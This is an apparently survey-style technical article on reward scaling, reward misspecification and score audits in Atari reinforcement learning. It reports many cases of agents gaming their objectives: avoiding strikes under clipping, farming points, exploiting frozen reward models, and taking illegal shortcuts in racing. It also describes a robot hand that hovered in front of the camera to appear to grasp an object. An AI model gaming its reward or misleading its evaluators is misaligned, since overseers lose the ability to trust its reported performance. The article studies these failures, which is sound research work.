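### Why DQN clipped its rewards

Point values vary widely between Atari games. No reward in Pong is larger than 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. The highest scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023).

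This is a problem for a neural network because larger points produce larger changes to its weights. In its simplest form, one training update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta\, q(S_t, A_t)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, δ is the error in the network's estimate, and α is the learning rate, which researchers choose in advance. If every reward in a game were 1,000 times larger, the errors would also be about 1,000 times larger. So a learning rate that works in Pong could ruin the network's training in Ms. Pac-Man, while the network would learn very little in Pong at a rate that is safe for Ms. Pac-Man. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that the effect is stronger in the network's earlier layers. Doubling the points quadruples the updates to those layers, because the error and the weights of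 the last layer both grow.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wanted one algorithm to learn seven games with the same settings, so during training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They tested the agent on the real score. They conceded that this clipping could hurt performance, because the agent can't tell a large reward from a small one.

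The 2015 version of DQN clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so when points are whole numbers, every gain counts as 1 and every loss as −1. A year later, van Hasselt and colleagues, including two of DQN's creators, Volodymyr Mnih and David Silver, called clipping unsatisfying because it assumes that collecting rewards often is a good way to get a high score in Atari games. They also objected that it changes the agent's objective, sometimes enough to produce visibly different play.

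Without discounting, the clipped return is simply

$$G_{\text{clipped}} = N_+ - N_-$$

where N₊ is the number of steps on which the score rose and N₋ the number on which it fell. Two pellets in Ms. Pac-Man are therefore worth twice as much to the agent as a 1,600-point ghost.

### Strikes and single pins in Bowling

Toromanoff and colleagues give Bowling as an example of a game where clipping makes bad play earn more than good play. They report that the agent learns to avoid strikes (knocking down all ten pins with the first ball) and spares (knocking down the rest with the second). They say that ten strikes in a row lead to a single reward of 300, but the best plan under clipping is to knock the pins down one by one.

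The table assumes the usual ten frames with up to two balls each, and no discounting:

| Way of playing | Raw return | Clipped return |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strikes, paid as one reward of 300 | 300 | 1 |
| One pin with each of 20 balls | 20 | 20 |
| One pin and then eight more in every frame | 90 | 20 |

Strikes rank far ahead under the raw score but last under the clipped score. The third row shows that clipping favours scoring with as many balls as possible, not hitting single pins, because the agent gets the same reward whether a ball hits one pin or eight.

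The exact figures depend on when the game adds the points. If it added 30 points for each strike separately, ten strikes would have a clipped return of 10, still half of what 20 weak balls earn. The strikes would have the higher clipped return only if the game split the points for each one across several steps.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) uses an even simpler example, a game of bowling with only one throw. Under clipping, any throw that hits at least one pin is optimal, so a strike is no better than hitting a single pin. In the full game, clipping makes a strike worse than hitting fewer pins, because a strike ends the frame and the agent loses its second chance to score.

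Published scores fit this explanation only roughly. The clipped agent in van Hasselt and colleagues' comparison averaged 68 points in Bowling. That is too many for an agent that knocks down only single pins, but it is consistent with one that avoids strikes and spares, since the maximum score without them is 90. Rainbow, another clipped agent, averaged 30 points in Pohlen and colleagues' table, slightly below the 35 for random play, which looks more like an agent that has learned very little. Toromanoff and colleagues didn't train an unclipped agent to test their diagnosis.

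By avoiding strikes, the agent exploits the clipped reward, so the fault lies in a setting that the researchers added. This isn't an exploit of the game by the definition used so far, because it lowers the measured score.

### Large penalties under clipping

Clipping also limits the effect of a penalty. However many points the game takes away in one step, the agent loses only 1, so without discounting, any two positive rewards outweigh a single penalty. Suppose a route contains five treasures worth 10 points each and ends with a penalty of 1,000. The raw return is −950, but the clipped return is 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent would prefer the route to staying put.

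Ecoffet and colleagues name Pitfall and Skiing as games in which the relative size of rewards and punishments matters. But training on unclipped rewards doesn't guarantee better play. When van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with their own method, the average score in Skiing fell from −9,022 to −13,585 (random play scores −17,098). In Pitfall, it rose from −30 to −3, still far from the human score of 6,464. An agent can avoid penalties in Pitfall by doing very little, but it has to find treasure to score thousands of points.

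Limiting penalties helps when a score counter resets. Some counters return to zero after reaching a million, and the benchmark software then reports a reward of about minus a million. Clipping reduces this penalty to 1. Without clipping, an agent could learn to avoid reaching a million points.

### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues' alternative to clipping is called Pop-Art, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". A target is the number that the network's estimate should move towards, in DQN's case the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. Pop-Art keeps a running average μ of these targets and a running measure σ of how widely they vary. For each new target Y, the program calculates

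$$\mu_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta Y, \qquad \nu_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\nu + \beta Y^2, \qquad \sigma_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{\nu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{new}}^2}$$

where ν is a running average of the squared targets and β sets how quickly the averages change. The network learns to predict the normalised target (Y − μ)/σ, which has a similar size in every game. To get an estimate in real points, the program reverses the calculation:

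$$q = \sigma\,(w \cdot x + b) + \mu$$

Here x is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, and w and b are the weights of the last layer.

This creates a new difficulty. Each time μ and σ change, every estimate changes with them, including those that were already correct. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

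Putting these into the formula for q gives exactly the old estimate, because σ_new and μ_new cancel out.

Suppose μ is 20, σ is 10 and the network's normalised output for some action is 0.5. The estimate is 10 × 0.5 + 20 = 25 points. A few very large rewards then raise μ to 50 and σ to 100. Without the correction, the same output would give an estimate of 100 × 0.5 + 50 = 100 points, although nothing about that action has changed. The correction changes the output to −0.25, which keeps the estimate at 25.

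Unlike clipping, Pop-Art doesn't change which policy is best, because its estimates remain in the game's actual points. It also limits how much one unexpected reward can disrupt learning. However large the reward, the absolute value of a normalised target can't exceed √((1 − β)/β), which is just under 100 when β is 0.0001.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether the correction matters by training small networks to read binary numbers. Most of the numbers were below 1,024, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Networks that normalised without the correction made large errors on the small numbers after each large one. Pop-Art did much better across 50 repetitions.

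They then trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 Atari games and measured the typical size of the gradient in each game, which determines how far an update moves the weights. Leaving out the most extreme games, these sizes differed by a factor of more than a million with raw rewards, almost 10,000 with clipping, and less than 100 with Pop-Art. Clipping only partly solved the problem because it makes all rewards the same size, but some games still give them much more often than others.

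### What happened to play and scores

Pop-Art performed at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was close to zero, but some individual games changed dramatically:

| Game | Random play | Clipped | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Bowling | 23 | 68 | 102 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
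| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Wizard of Wor | 564 | 7,492 | 483 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Bowling, an average of 102 requires some strikes or spares. Scores also improved in Centipede, where the clipped agent had earned less than half of the 12,890 points that a player can get by holding down a single action.

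In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mother ship, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mother ship and shot at anything that moved. The Pop-Art agent probably looked like the better player to a human observer, but the clipped agent scored more in the long run because its strategy was safer. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and looked only about a dozen seconds ahead, so their objective still differed from the game score even without clipping. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the Pop-Art agent's lower score partly to this discounting.

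The agents in Star Gunner and Wizard of Wor scored lower than random play, so they probably failed to learn rather than learning a different style of play.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping, because the Pop-Art agents also trained with a newly tuned learning rate and without a limit on the error δ, which ordinary Double DQN also clips. The scores for the clipped agent came from an earlier paper. The table also omits the third version, which used neither clipping nor Pop-Art. Van Hasselt and colleagues thought it was impossible to find a suitable learning rate for that version. The direct observations of play in Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot are therefore better evidence that clipping changes behaviour than any single score.

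Researchers have since handled reward scale in other ways. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) applied Pop-Art to agents that learn many tasks at once. In Go-Explore's second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues multiplied all of a game's rewards by one number, chosen so that estimated values were about the same size in every game. This scaling keeps a 1,000-point reward 100 times as large as a 10-point one. Choosing the number requires knowing roughly what a good score is before training starts, which Ecoffet and colleagues had already learned from the first phase.

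*Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that Adam, an optimiser (the procedure that applies the updates), seems to cancel many of the differences in scale for an agent that makes a single set of value estimates. With simpler optimisers, performance was close to random play. This weakens the original case for clipping, though Mnih and colleagues also used an adaptive optimiser, RMSProp, and still found clipping helpful.

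### Compressing the whole return

Pohlen and colleagues took a different approach. Their agent receives the real rewards, but its network estimates a compressed version of the return. The compression function is

$$h(z) = \text{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + \varepsilon z, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01$$

The square root shrinks large numbers much more than small ones, and the sign makes the compression symmetric for gains and losses. The small term εz keeps the curve from becoming too flat, so the program can reliably convert a compressed value back into points.

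| Return in points, z | 1 | 20 | 300 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed value, h(z) | 0.42 | 3.8 | 19.3 | 199 | 10,999 |

After each step, the program converts the network's estimate for the next situation back into points, discounts it, adds the reward and compresses the result. The target is therefore

$$h\left(R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a h^{-1}\big(q(S_{t+1}, a)\big)\right)$$

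The function h always increases, so a larger return always has a larger compressed value. In Bowling, the 300-point game has a compressed value of 19.3 and the 20-point game has 3.8, so strikes remain the better choice. Clipping can change this order because it applies to each reward before the rewards are added up, so the number of rewards can matter more than their total.

Applying h to each reward separately would cause the same kind of problem. One reward of 300 would count as 19.3, while 50 rewards of 1, worth only 50 points in total, would count as 50 × 0.424 = 21.2. The program keeps returns in the correct order only if it applies h to the whole return.

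In a deterministic game, this target has the right solution. Let Q\* be the true value of each action under the best policy, and suppose the network has learned h(Q\*) for every situation. Undoing the compression of the next estimate gives Q\*, adding the reward gives the true value of the current action, and compressing that gives h(Q\*) again. The error is zero, so training doesn't change the network. The action with the highest compressed value is also the one with the highest true value.

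With randomness, the agent has to average over several outcomes, and the average of compressed returns isn't the same as the compressed average. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 40 points and a 50 percent chance of 100 points, and the game then ends:

| Choice | Average points | Average compressed value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points for certain | 40 | h(40) = 5.8 |
| 100 points or nothing | 50 | ½ h(100) = 5.0 |

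Because of the compression, the agent values the gamble at only about 32 points, so it prefers the certain 40 even though the gamble earns more on average. With losses, it prefers the risk and would choose a 50 percent chance of losing 100 points over a certain loss of 40.

Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of the right solution doesn't extend to random games. They do prove that training there would settle on some single solution, but only if the discount factor is below

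$$\frac{1}{(0.5+\varepsilon)\cdot(1/\varepsilon)} = \frac{1}{0.51 \times 100} \approx 0.02$$

Their agent used 0.999, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Training may still work at that setting, because the guarantee gives only a sufficient condition.

This limitation arises in practice with sticky actions, because they make the result of an action uncertain. The agent may face uncertainty even without them. Mnih and colleagues point out that the current screen doesn't fully reveal the state of the game, so two situations that look identical can continue differently.

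Pohlen and colleagues tested the method on 42 games, using demonstrations from an expert player to help the agent find rewards. The agent beat the average human in 39 of them, or 40 with a larger network. In a follow-up on six games, removing the compression made performance significantly worse. Replacing the compression with Pop-Art also hurt performance overall, perhaps because the demonstrations contained large rewards from the start, before Pop-Art's averages had time to adjust. Neither test compared compression with clipping while keeping everything else the same.

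This also limits what we can conclude from the agent's 216 points in Bowling, where the average human scored 161 and the expert's best game was 149. The demonstrations could have helped, although an earlier agent that also learned from them scored only 97. The discount factor could have helped too. The expert's games lasted about 2,000 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.999, 300 points received at the end of such a game would be worth about 41 points at the start. With the usual 0.99, they would be worth less than a millionth of a point, so an agent could fail to learn the value of strikes even without clipping.

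Learning from real points doesn't remove loopholes in the game's scoring rule. The agent averaged 507,213 points in Road Runner and 104,160 in Krull, while the expert's best scores were 20,200 and 13,730. Both games have known exploits. Pohlen and colleagues don't describe how the agent played them, but one would expect scores like these if a better optimiser had found a better way to farm points.

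### Evolution strategies without clipping

An evolution strategy does not need clipping because only the ranking of the final scores affects its updates. Chrabaszcz and colleagues therefore trained on the raw score and observed that their agents focused more on high-value targets, sometimes neglecting the game's main objective.

In Space Invaders, a mother ship occasionally crosses the top of the screen, and the best agent hit it every time. In Alien, an agent waited at the enemies' spawn point.

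The mother ship is a bonus target the game's designers included, so shooting it is hardly an exploit. Farming the spawn point in Alien is closer to one. In both cases, the agent responded to the points the game awards, and any fault lies in the scoring rule. Clipping would have removed the extra value of these targets, but it might have encouraged the agent to farm something easier to score from instead.

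Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't train clipped agents for comparison, so their explanation is plausible but untested. Scores from other methods give little sign that clipping hurts performance in these two games. When van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art, the average score rose only from 2,526 to 2,590 in Space Invaders and fell from 3,748 to 3,214 in Alien.

### Clipping in later work

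Some researchers still clip rewards. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and reports the raw game score, as Mnih and colleagues did in 2013. It combines this older practice with sticky actions, following newer advice to make the games less deterministic.

The most direct test of clipping came from the 2023 study of reward scale mentioned earlier. The study trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, on 57 Atari games with and without clipping, and repeated the training several times. It also tested techniques from DreamerV3, an agent designed to handle rewards of very different sizes. It uses the median human-normalised score, which rescales each game so that random play is 0 percent and a human reference is 100 percent. The median is reasonable for comparing overall performance, but it could stay the same even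 if an agent stopped hunting ghosts in one game and started farming enemies in another.

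## Experiments that distort the score or replace it with human judgement

Clipping distorts the score as a side effect of keeping training stable. Other researchers have distorted the score deliberately, or hidden it from the agent and asked people to judge the play instead. They still record the original score, so they can check whether an agent that does better on the substitute measure also plays the game better.

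### River Raid with altered rewards

In River Raid, the player flies a plane over a river and scores by destroying enemies. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on one reward, the proxy, and measured them on another, which they call the true reward. They tried two pairs:

- Smooth flying. The true reward favours staying alive for as long as possible while moving smoothly. The proxy is the same except that it penalises jerky movement too lightly. (The paper's summary table describes the goal as scoring points, not staying alive.)
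- The "pacifist run". The proxy rewards staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The true reward is the game's score.

For both pairs, the researchers varied the size of the agent's neural network, and larger networks did not lower the true reward in either case. In their simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood sugar control, however, larger networks lowered the true reward with five of seven altered rewards.

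Longer training did cause harm. In the smooth-flying experiment, the two rewards rose together at first, but further training on the proxy then lowered the true reward. A simple model suggests why. Let S be the number of frames survived and M the amount of jerky movement, with

$$R_{\text{true}} = S - \lambda M, \qquad R_{\text{proxy}} = S - \kappa M, \qquad \kappa < \lambda$$

If a change in the policy adds ΔS frames and ΔM jerks, it raises the proxy and lowers the true reward whenever

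$$\kappa < \frac{\Delta S}{\Delta M} < \lambda$$

In an invented example, each jerk subtracts λ = 1 from the true reward and κ = 0.1 from the proxy. Early in training, the agent might learn to survive 100 more frames with 20 more jerks, which adds 98 to the proxy and 80 to the true reward. Later it might gain 10 more frames with 50 more jerks, which raises the proxy by 5 but lowers the true reward by 40. An agent that first makes the improvements that need few jerks per extra frame would produce the pattern that Pan and colleagues saw.

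The pacifist reward worked well, although it looks like a worse substitute for the score. Larger networks shot less, but they steered better, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints.

Some pacifist agents, however, found a bug that stops the plane at the beginning of the level while the simulation continues. A parked plane survives without shooting, so it earns a high proxy reward, but it passes no checkpoints. The two rewards therefore agree as a trend across network sizes, but not for every agent. Pan and colleagues don't report how many agents did this or whether the bug was in the game or the emulator. The agents may simply have avoided starting, like a Tennis agent that doesn't serve. An agent trained on the score would have had no incentive to stay parked.

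### Fitting a reward to human comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, hid the score completely. They blacked it out on the screen and took the agent's reward from a second neural network, the reward model, which they fitted to people's opinions of the agent's play. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent plays and learns to collect the reward that the model predicts from the last four frames.
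2. The program shows a person two clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

Let R̂₁ and R̂₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}$$

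If the sums are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is 73 percent. Training reduces the total of −ln P̂ over all comparisons, where P̂ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks the first clip, this comparison adds 0.31 to the total. If they pick the second, it adds 1.31, so a choice with a low predicted probability changes the model more. The team also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the 73 percent to 71 and limits how much a careless click can change the model.

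The team tested the method on seven Atari games. Contractors played each game for five minutes and then supplied 5,500 comparisons for a single training run. As a baseline, the team also trained agents on simulated comparisons, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher real score. In most games, agents trained on human comparisons did about as well as those trained on simulated ones, or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

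In Enduro, a racing game about overtaking other cars, the agent trained on human feedback beat one trained on the game's score with a similar learning algorithm. Random driving rarely gets past another car, so the score gave the second agent little to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, which served as a useful shaping reward for the first agent. However, a single run is weak evidence, and the agent only matched what DQN had achieved with the score.

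The researchers then trained an Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars, a goal for which the game's score would have been the wrong reward. They used about 1,300 comparisons they had made themselves. The agent stayed level for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background confused it.

### When the reward model stops changing

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning and not updating the reward model afterwards. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so the same rally went on and on. The comparisons were simulated, so human error can't be the reason. An untrained agent loses nearly every point, so early clips probably contain many examples of conceding and few of scoring. A reward model fitted to them can learn to penalize missing the ball without learning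 to reward scoring.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested a frozen reward model more directly. Their agents first learned to imitate an expert player's recorded games and then improved with a reward model, using up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them simulated. The team tried nine games and did three runs per setting with simulated comparisons. They then froze the reward model from each game's best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

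The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, although a finished reward model might be expected to make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. Their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the model overvalued, even though it had successfully trained an earlier agent.

The researchers trace this partly to timing. Their models matched the real score closely across 1,000 steps but less closely across 25. Suppose a model gives its reward when the agent stands next to a key, just before the agent picks it up. In most clips the total comes out right. But an agent that trains on this model can repeatedly approach the key and back away, collecting the reward each time, much like the bicycle that earned its shaping reward by riding in circles.

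### What continued feedback did and did not correct

An agent that cannot see the score can still exploit the reward model that replaces it, but Ibarz and colleagues found that this persisted only when they froze the model. When they updated it regularly, agents did not come to rely on the loopholes in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

The correction works because the program draws new clips from the agent's recent play. Once the agent spends much of its time stepping back and forth beside a key, clips of that behaviour start to appear. The annotator prefers clips in which something useful happens, and the next update lowers the reward for the trick. This can be slow, since in the runs with human annotators, people labelled new clips only about every six hours, and all their comparisons covered less than 1 percent of the agent's play. Scores sometimes dropped for a while as the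 predicted reward rose, especially when the answers contained mistakes.

Continued feedback can bring the reward model closer to the annotator's judgement, but this doesn't help when that judgement differs from the aim of the game. In Pong and Breakout, the human annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. This resembles dying on purpose in Road Runner, on a smaller scale. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down deaths, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. More answers of the same kind would have strengthened these habits. Annotators also got 5 to 10 percent of comparisons wrong, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

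Comparisons also reveal little about the size of a reward. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. In Seaquest, comparisons therefore didn't show how much more the agent could earn by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting enemies. The researchers had also replaced the end-of-episode signal with a small penalty, and the agent gained more from extra shooting time underwater than it lost to the penalty. It never learned to surface and scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for a similar agent trained on the real score. Poor exploration may also have contributed to this failure, since the earlier evolved agents ran out of oxygen in Seaquest without any such penalty or reward model.

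An agent can also mislead the annotator. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from the same line of research at OpenAI, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, since more opinions from the same camera angle would not have helped.

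### OpenAI's three proposals after CoastRunners

After its boat circled in the lagoon, OpenAI suggested three ways to avoid such problems: learning from human demonstrations, using human feedback, and working out a reward from many similar games.

The case for demonstrations was that nearly everyone tries to finish the race, so an agent that copies people would do the same. This would probably have kept the boat out of the lagoon, but it might not have made the boat good at racing. With only about 1,000 comparisons, Ibarz and colleagues' combined method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Even then, the agents often fell far short of the person they had learned from:

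| Game | Expert's average | Demonstrations and simulated comparisons | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where rewards are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the expert wasn't very good at the game. Demonstrations also do little to prevent agents from exploiting the score if it remains the reward. Pohlen and colleagues' agent learned from an expert but probably still farmed points in Road Runner.

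Human feedback has the best evidence behind it. OpenAI thought that a very small amount might have stopped the circling, which is believable given that an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from 1,300 human comparisons. But much depends on what people see. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. In a 1.7-second clip, a boat hitting a target in the lagoon may look as good as one hitting a target on the course, so people following those instructions could have rewarded the loop.

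OpenAI had suggested judging whole episodes or sharing control with the agent. Anyone who watches a whole episode will notice that the boat never finishes the race, but they can judge far fewer episodes than clips in an hour. Saunders and colleagues found that shared control only partly stopped the agent from dying deliberately in Road Runner.

Human feedback can correct the score instead of replacing it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell (2025) proposes keeping a hand-written reward and learning a correction from human comparisons, reasoning that a few corrected steps may be enough. For the boat, that could mean cancelling the points for the three targets in the lagoon.

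The third proposal was to infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games, most of which presumably reward finishing. None of the Atari experiments above tested this. OpenAI warned that the inference could go wrong, for instance by applying a mild penalty for leaving the road in a setting where leaving it is dangerous. The frozen reward models are another reason for caution, because new agents exploited them even in the game they came from. A reward inferred from other games would have at least as much room for error.

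The closest thing to a test comes from language models that write reward functions, since they also draw on general knowledge instead of one game's score. These models can make familiar mistakes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes one in a small grid game where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. The language model's first reward function included 0.01 points for every step spent holding the key and 0.25 for opening the door, so carrying the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The model removed the bonus for holding the key in a later version, after the researchers gave it diagnostics from training.

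Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried the approach on the console racing game Gran Turismo 7. They asked a language model for a reward that would make an agent win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions, the program trained agents on five of them, and a second model that could also process video picked the best agent. A researcher then described that agent's behaviour, and the language model used the description to write the next set.

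Some agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. Ma and colleagues therefore disqualified any agent that spent too long off the course or in contact with other cars, using limits based on GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent. All ten final agents passed when a person wrote the comments, but only three of ten passed when a language model wrote them. That difference is too large to be explained by chance, and it came from a few written comments rather than thousands of comparisons. The counts don't show how many of the seven disqualified agents had taken shortcuts and how many had just driven badly.

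## Audits of record scores: time limits, counter overflow and human baselines

A published score can mislead even when the agent plays well. Toromanoff and colleagues, who reported the loop in Bank Heist, found several such cases in 2019 while training Rainbow on 61 Atari games. The cause was usually how long researchers let an agent play, how the software added up the points, or which human they compared the agent with.

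### Time limits

In Atlantis, the player defends a city against passing ships, and a well-trained agent never loses. Its score is then roughly

$$S \approx v\,T$$

where v is the number of points it earns per minute and T is the episode cap in minutes. A 30-minute cap therefore pays about six times as much as a 5-minute cap. Researchers have used both. Machado and colleagues stopped play after 5 minutes, while most later papers allowed 30, so two equally good agents could appear in the literature with scores that differ by a factor of six. Toromanoff and colleagues name Enduro as another game where this happens.

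A time limit also makes strong agents hard to rank. Rainbow, Ape-X and IQN have almost the same published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all three play until time runs out. The small differences can reflect how fast each agent scores, but not which would have survived longest.

The highest Atlantis score that Toromanoff and colleagues found was 2,311,815, published in 2017 for the learning method PPO. They call it almost certainly wrong because it seems impossible to score that much in 30 minutes. The paper that introduced C51, one of Rainbow's components, contained the same mistake, and its authors later added a correction.

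The PPO score looked suspicious next to Rainbow's published score of 826,660. Over 30 minutes of play, Rainbow averaged about 27,600 points a minute, while the PPO agent would have needed 77,100. But PPO came from OpenAI, whose Gym software has a default limit of 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes. Over that time, the PPO score works out at an unremarkable 20,800 points a minute. If the PPO agent played under that limit, its score was correct and the mistake was to compare it with 30-minute scores.

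The same confusion may affect an Atlantis score of 3,837,300 that *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) lists under a 30-minute cap. The score comes from an agent in *GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) that adjusts how it explores during training. Over 30 minutes, it would be 128,000 points a minute. The review equates 30 minutes with 100,000 frames, which is close to the correct figure of 108,000. But if the program counted 100,000 decisions of four frames each, the agent had 111 minutes and earned about 34,500 points a minute, much closer to Rainbow's rate.

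Toromanoff and colleagues prefer no time limit. They argue that agents learn to do nothing in Tennis even with a limit, and that the limit distorts the results of every other game. Human players have also needed several hours to set their best scores.

Fan disagrees, partly because an agent in a game like Kangaroo can circle forever. He also thinks a 30-minute limit is a useful test of whether an agent can score quickly. Both positions are reasonable, since a capped score measures speed and an uncapped one also measures endurance. The choice can determine whether an agent beats the best human. At its published rate, Rainbow would need more than six hours to reach the human record of 10,604,840 points in Atlantis, so it falls far short with a 30-minute cap but passes the record without one. Publishing both scores would avoid the choice.

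### Counters that return to zero

Score rollover happens when a full score counter returns to zero. It did little harm to human players, who could remember that they had passed a million, but it causes trouble in the ALE because each reward is the difference between two successive scores.

Suppose a six-digit counter stands at 999,950 and the agent earns 100 points. The counter has no room for 1,000,050, so it shows 50. The software then calculates

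$$50 - 999{,}950 = -999{,}900$$

The agent has gained 100 points, but the software reports a loss of nearly a million. The total for the episode drops to 50, and the agent starts climbing again. If its true score is S, the reported score is what remains after subtracting as many whole millions as possible:

| Agent | True score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 2,350,000 | 350,000 |
| Weaker | 900,000 | 900,000 |

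Toromanoff and colleagues noticed the counter overflow in Asterix when the scores of their first Rainbow agent rose to a million and then collapsed to seemingly random values below that, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. They see the same pattern in the published results of Ape-X and the original Rainbow. If an agent passes a million many times, its reported scores should average around 500,000. Rainbow's published average in Asterix was 428,200, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

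They also found the problem in Video Pinball and Defender. They blame the emulator, but the counters in the original games also roll over, so it is more accurate to blame the wrapper, which treats the resulting drop as a loss of points. Reward clipping shrinks this false penalty, so an agent may learn to play very well even as its reported score becomes meaningless.

Toromanoff and colleagues saw no genuine reward below −1,000 in any of the 61 games, so the remedy is fairly simple. They recommend ignoring large negative rewards that appear to come from a rollover. In the example above, this would lose only the last 100 points. Adding a million to the false reward would recover them, since −999,900 + 1,000,000 = 100.

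Until Ecoffet and colleagues patched the ALE's limit of a million points, no agent could be shown to beat the human record of 1,219,200 in Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore, using information about the game, averaged 1,731,645 points, well above that record.

Even that score depended on Gym's limit of 400,000 frames. When the team removed the limit, one agent often scored more than 40 million points in 12.5 million frames, or about 58 hours of play. That is around 33 times the human record, but it mostly shows that the agent could keep playing.

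The list of affected games is probably incomplete. These are average scores from Go-Explore's first phase, over five runs per game:

| Game | Average score | On the 2019 rollover list |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 999,500 | yes |
| Video Pinball | 999,999 | yes |
| Frostbite | 999,990 | no |
| Q\*bert | 999,975 | no |
| Road Runner | 999,900 | no |
| Yars' Revenge | 999,998 | no |

The average Q\*bert score of 999,975 is so close to a million that every run must have almost reached it. The first phase keeps the sequence of actions with the highest final score. If going past a million wipes out the score, the best sequence is one that ends the game just before that happens. A counter that stops at its highest value would produce similar scores. Either way, the average probably reflects the counter's limit more than how much the agent could have scored.

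### Games that never end

Removing the episode cap revealed that BattleZone consistently got stuck. More than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the episode. Yars' Revenge also froze, but less often. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute the freezes to an emulator bug, though they don't report trying the games on a real console. They found the problem by chance and suspect that it affects other games too.

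A single freeze can ruin an agent's training. The standard training budget of 200 million frames is about 926 hours of play, so a frozen episode that ran for 100 hours would use up almost 11 percent of it. If the episode never ended, the agent would learn nothing more.

The proposed solution is to end an episode after 5 minutes (18,000 frames) without reward, instead of limiting the total playing time. A frozen game then uses less than 0.01 percent of the training budget, and a good player can continue for hours. The rule also ends a Tennis match in which the agent does not serve. But it could cut off a competent player in a game where rewards are more than 5 minutes apart.

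### The SABER rules

Toromanoff and colleagues combined these changes with earlier recommendations in a testing procedure called SABER, the Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning. The rules apply in both training and testing:

- The games use sticky actions with a probability of 25 percent.
- The agent can use all 18 actions, even in games where some of them do nothing.
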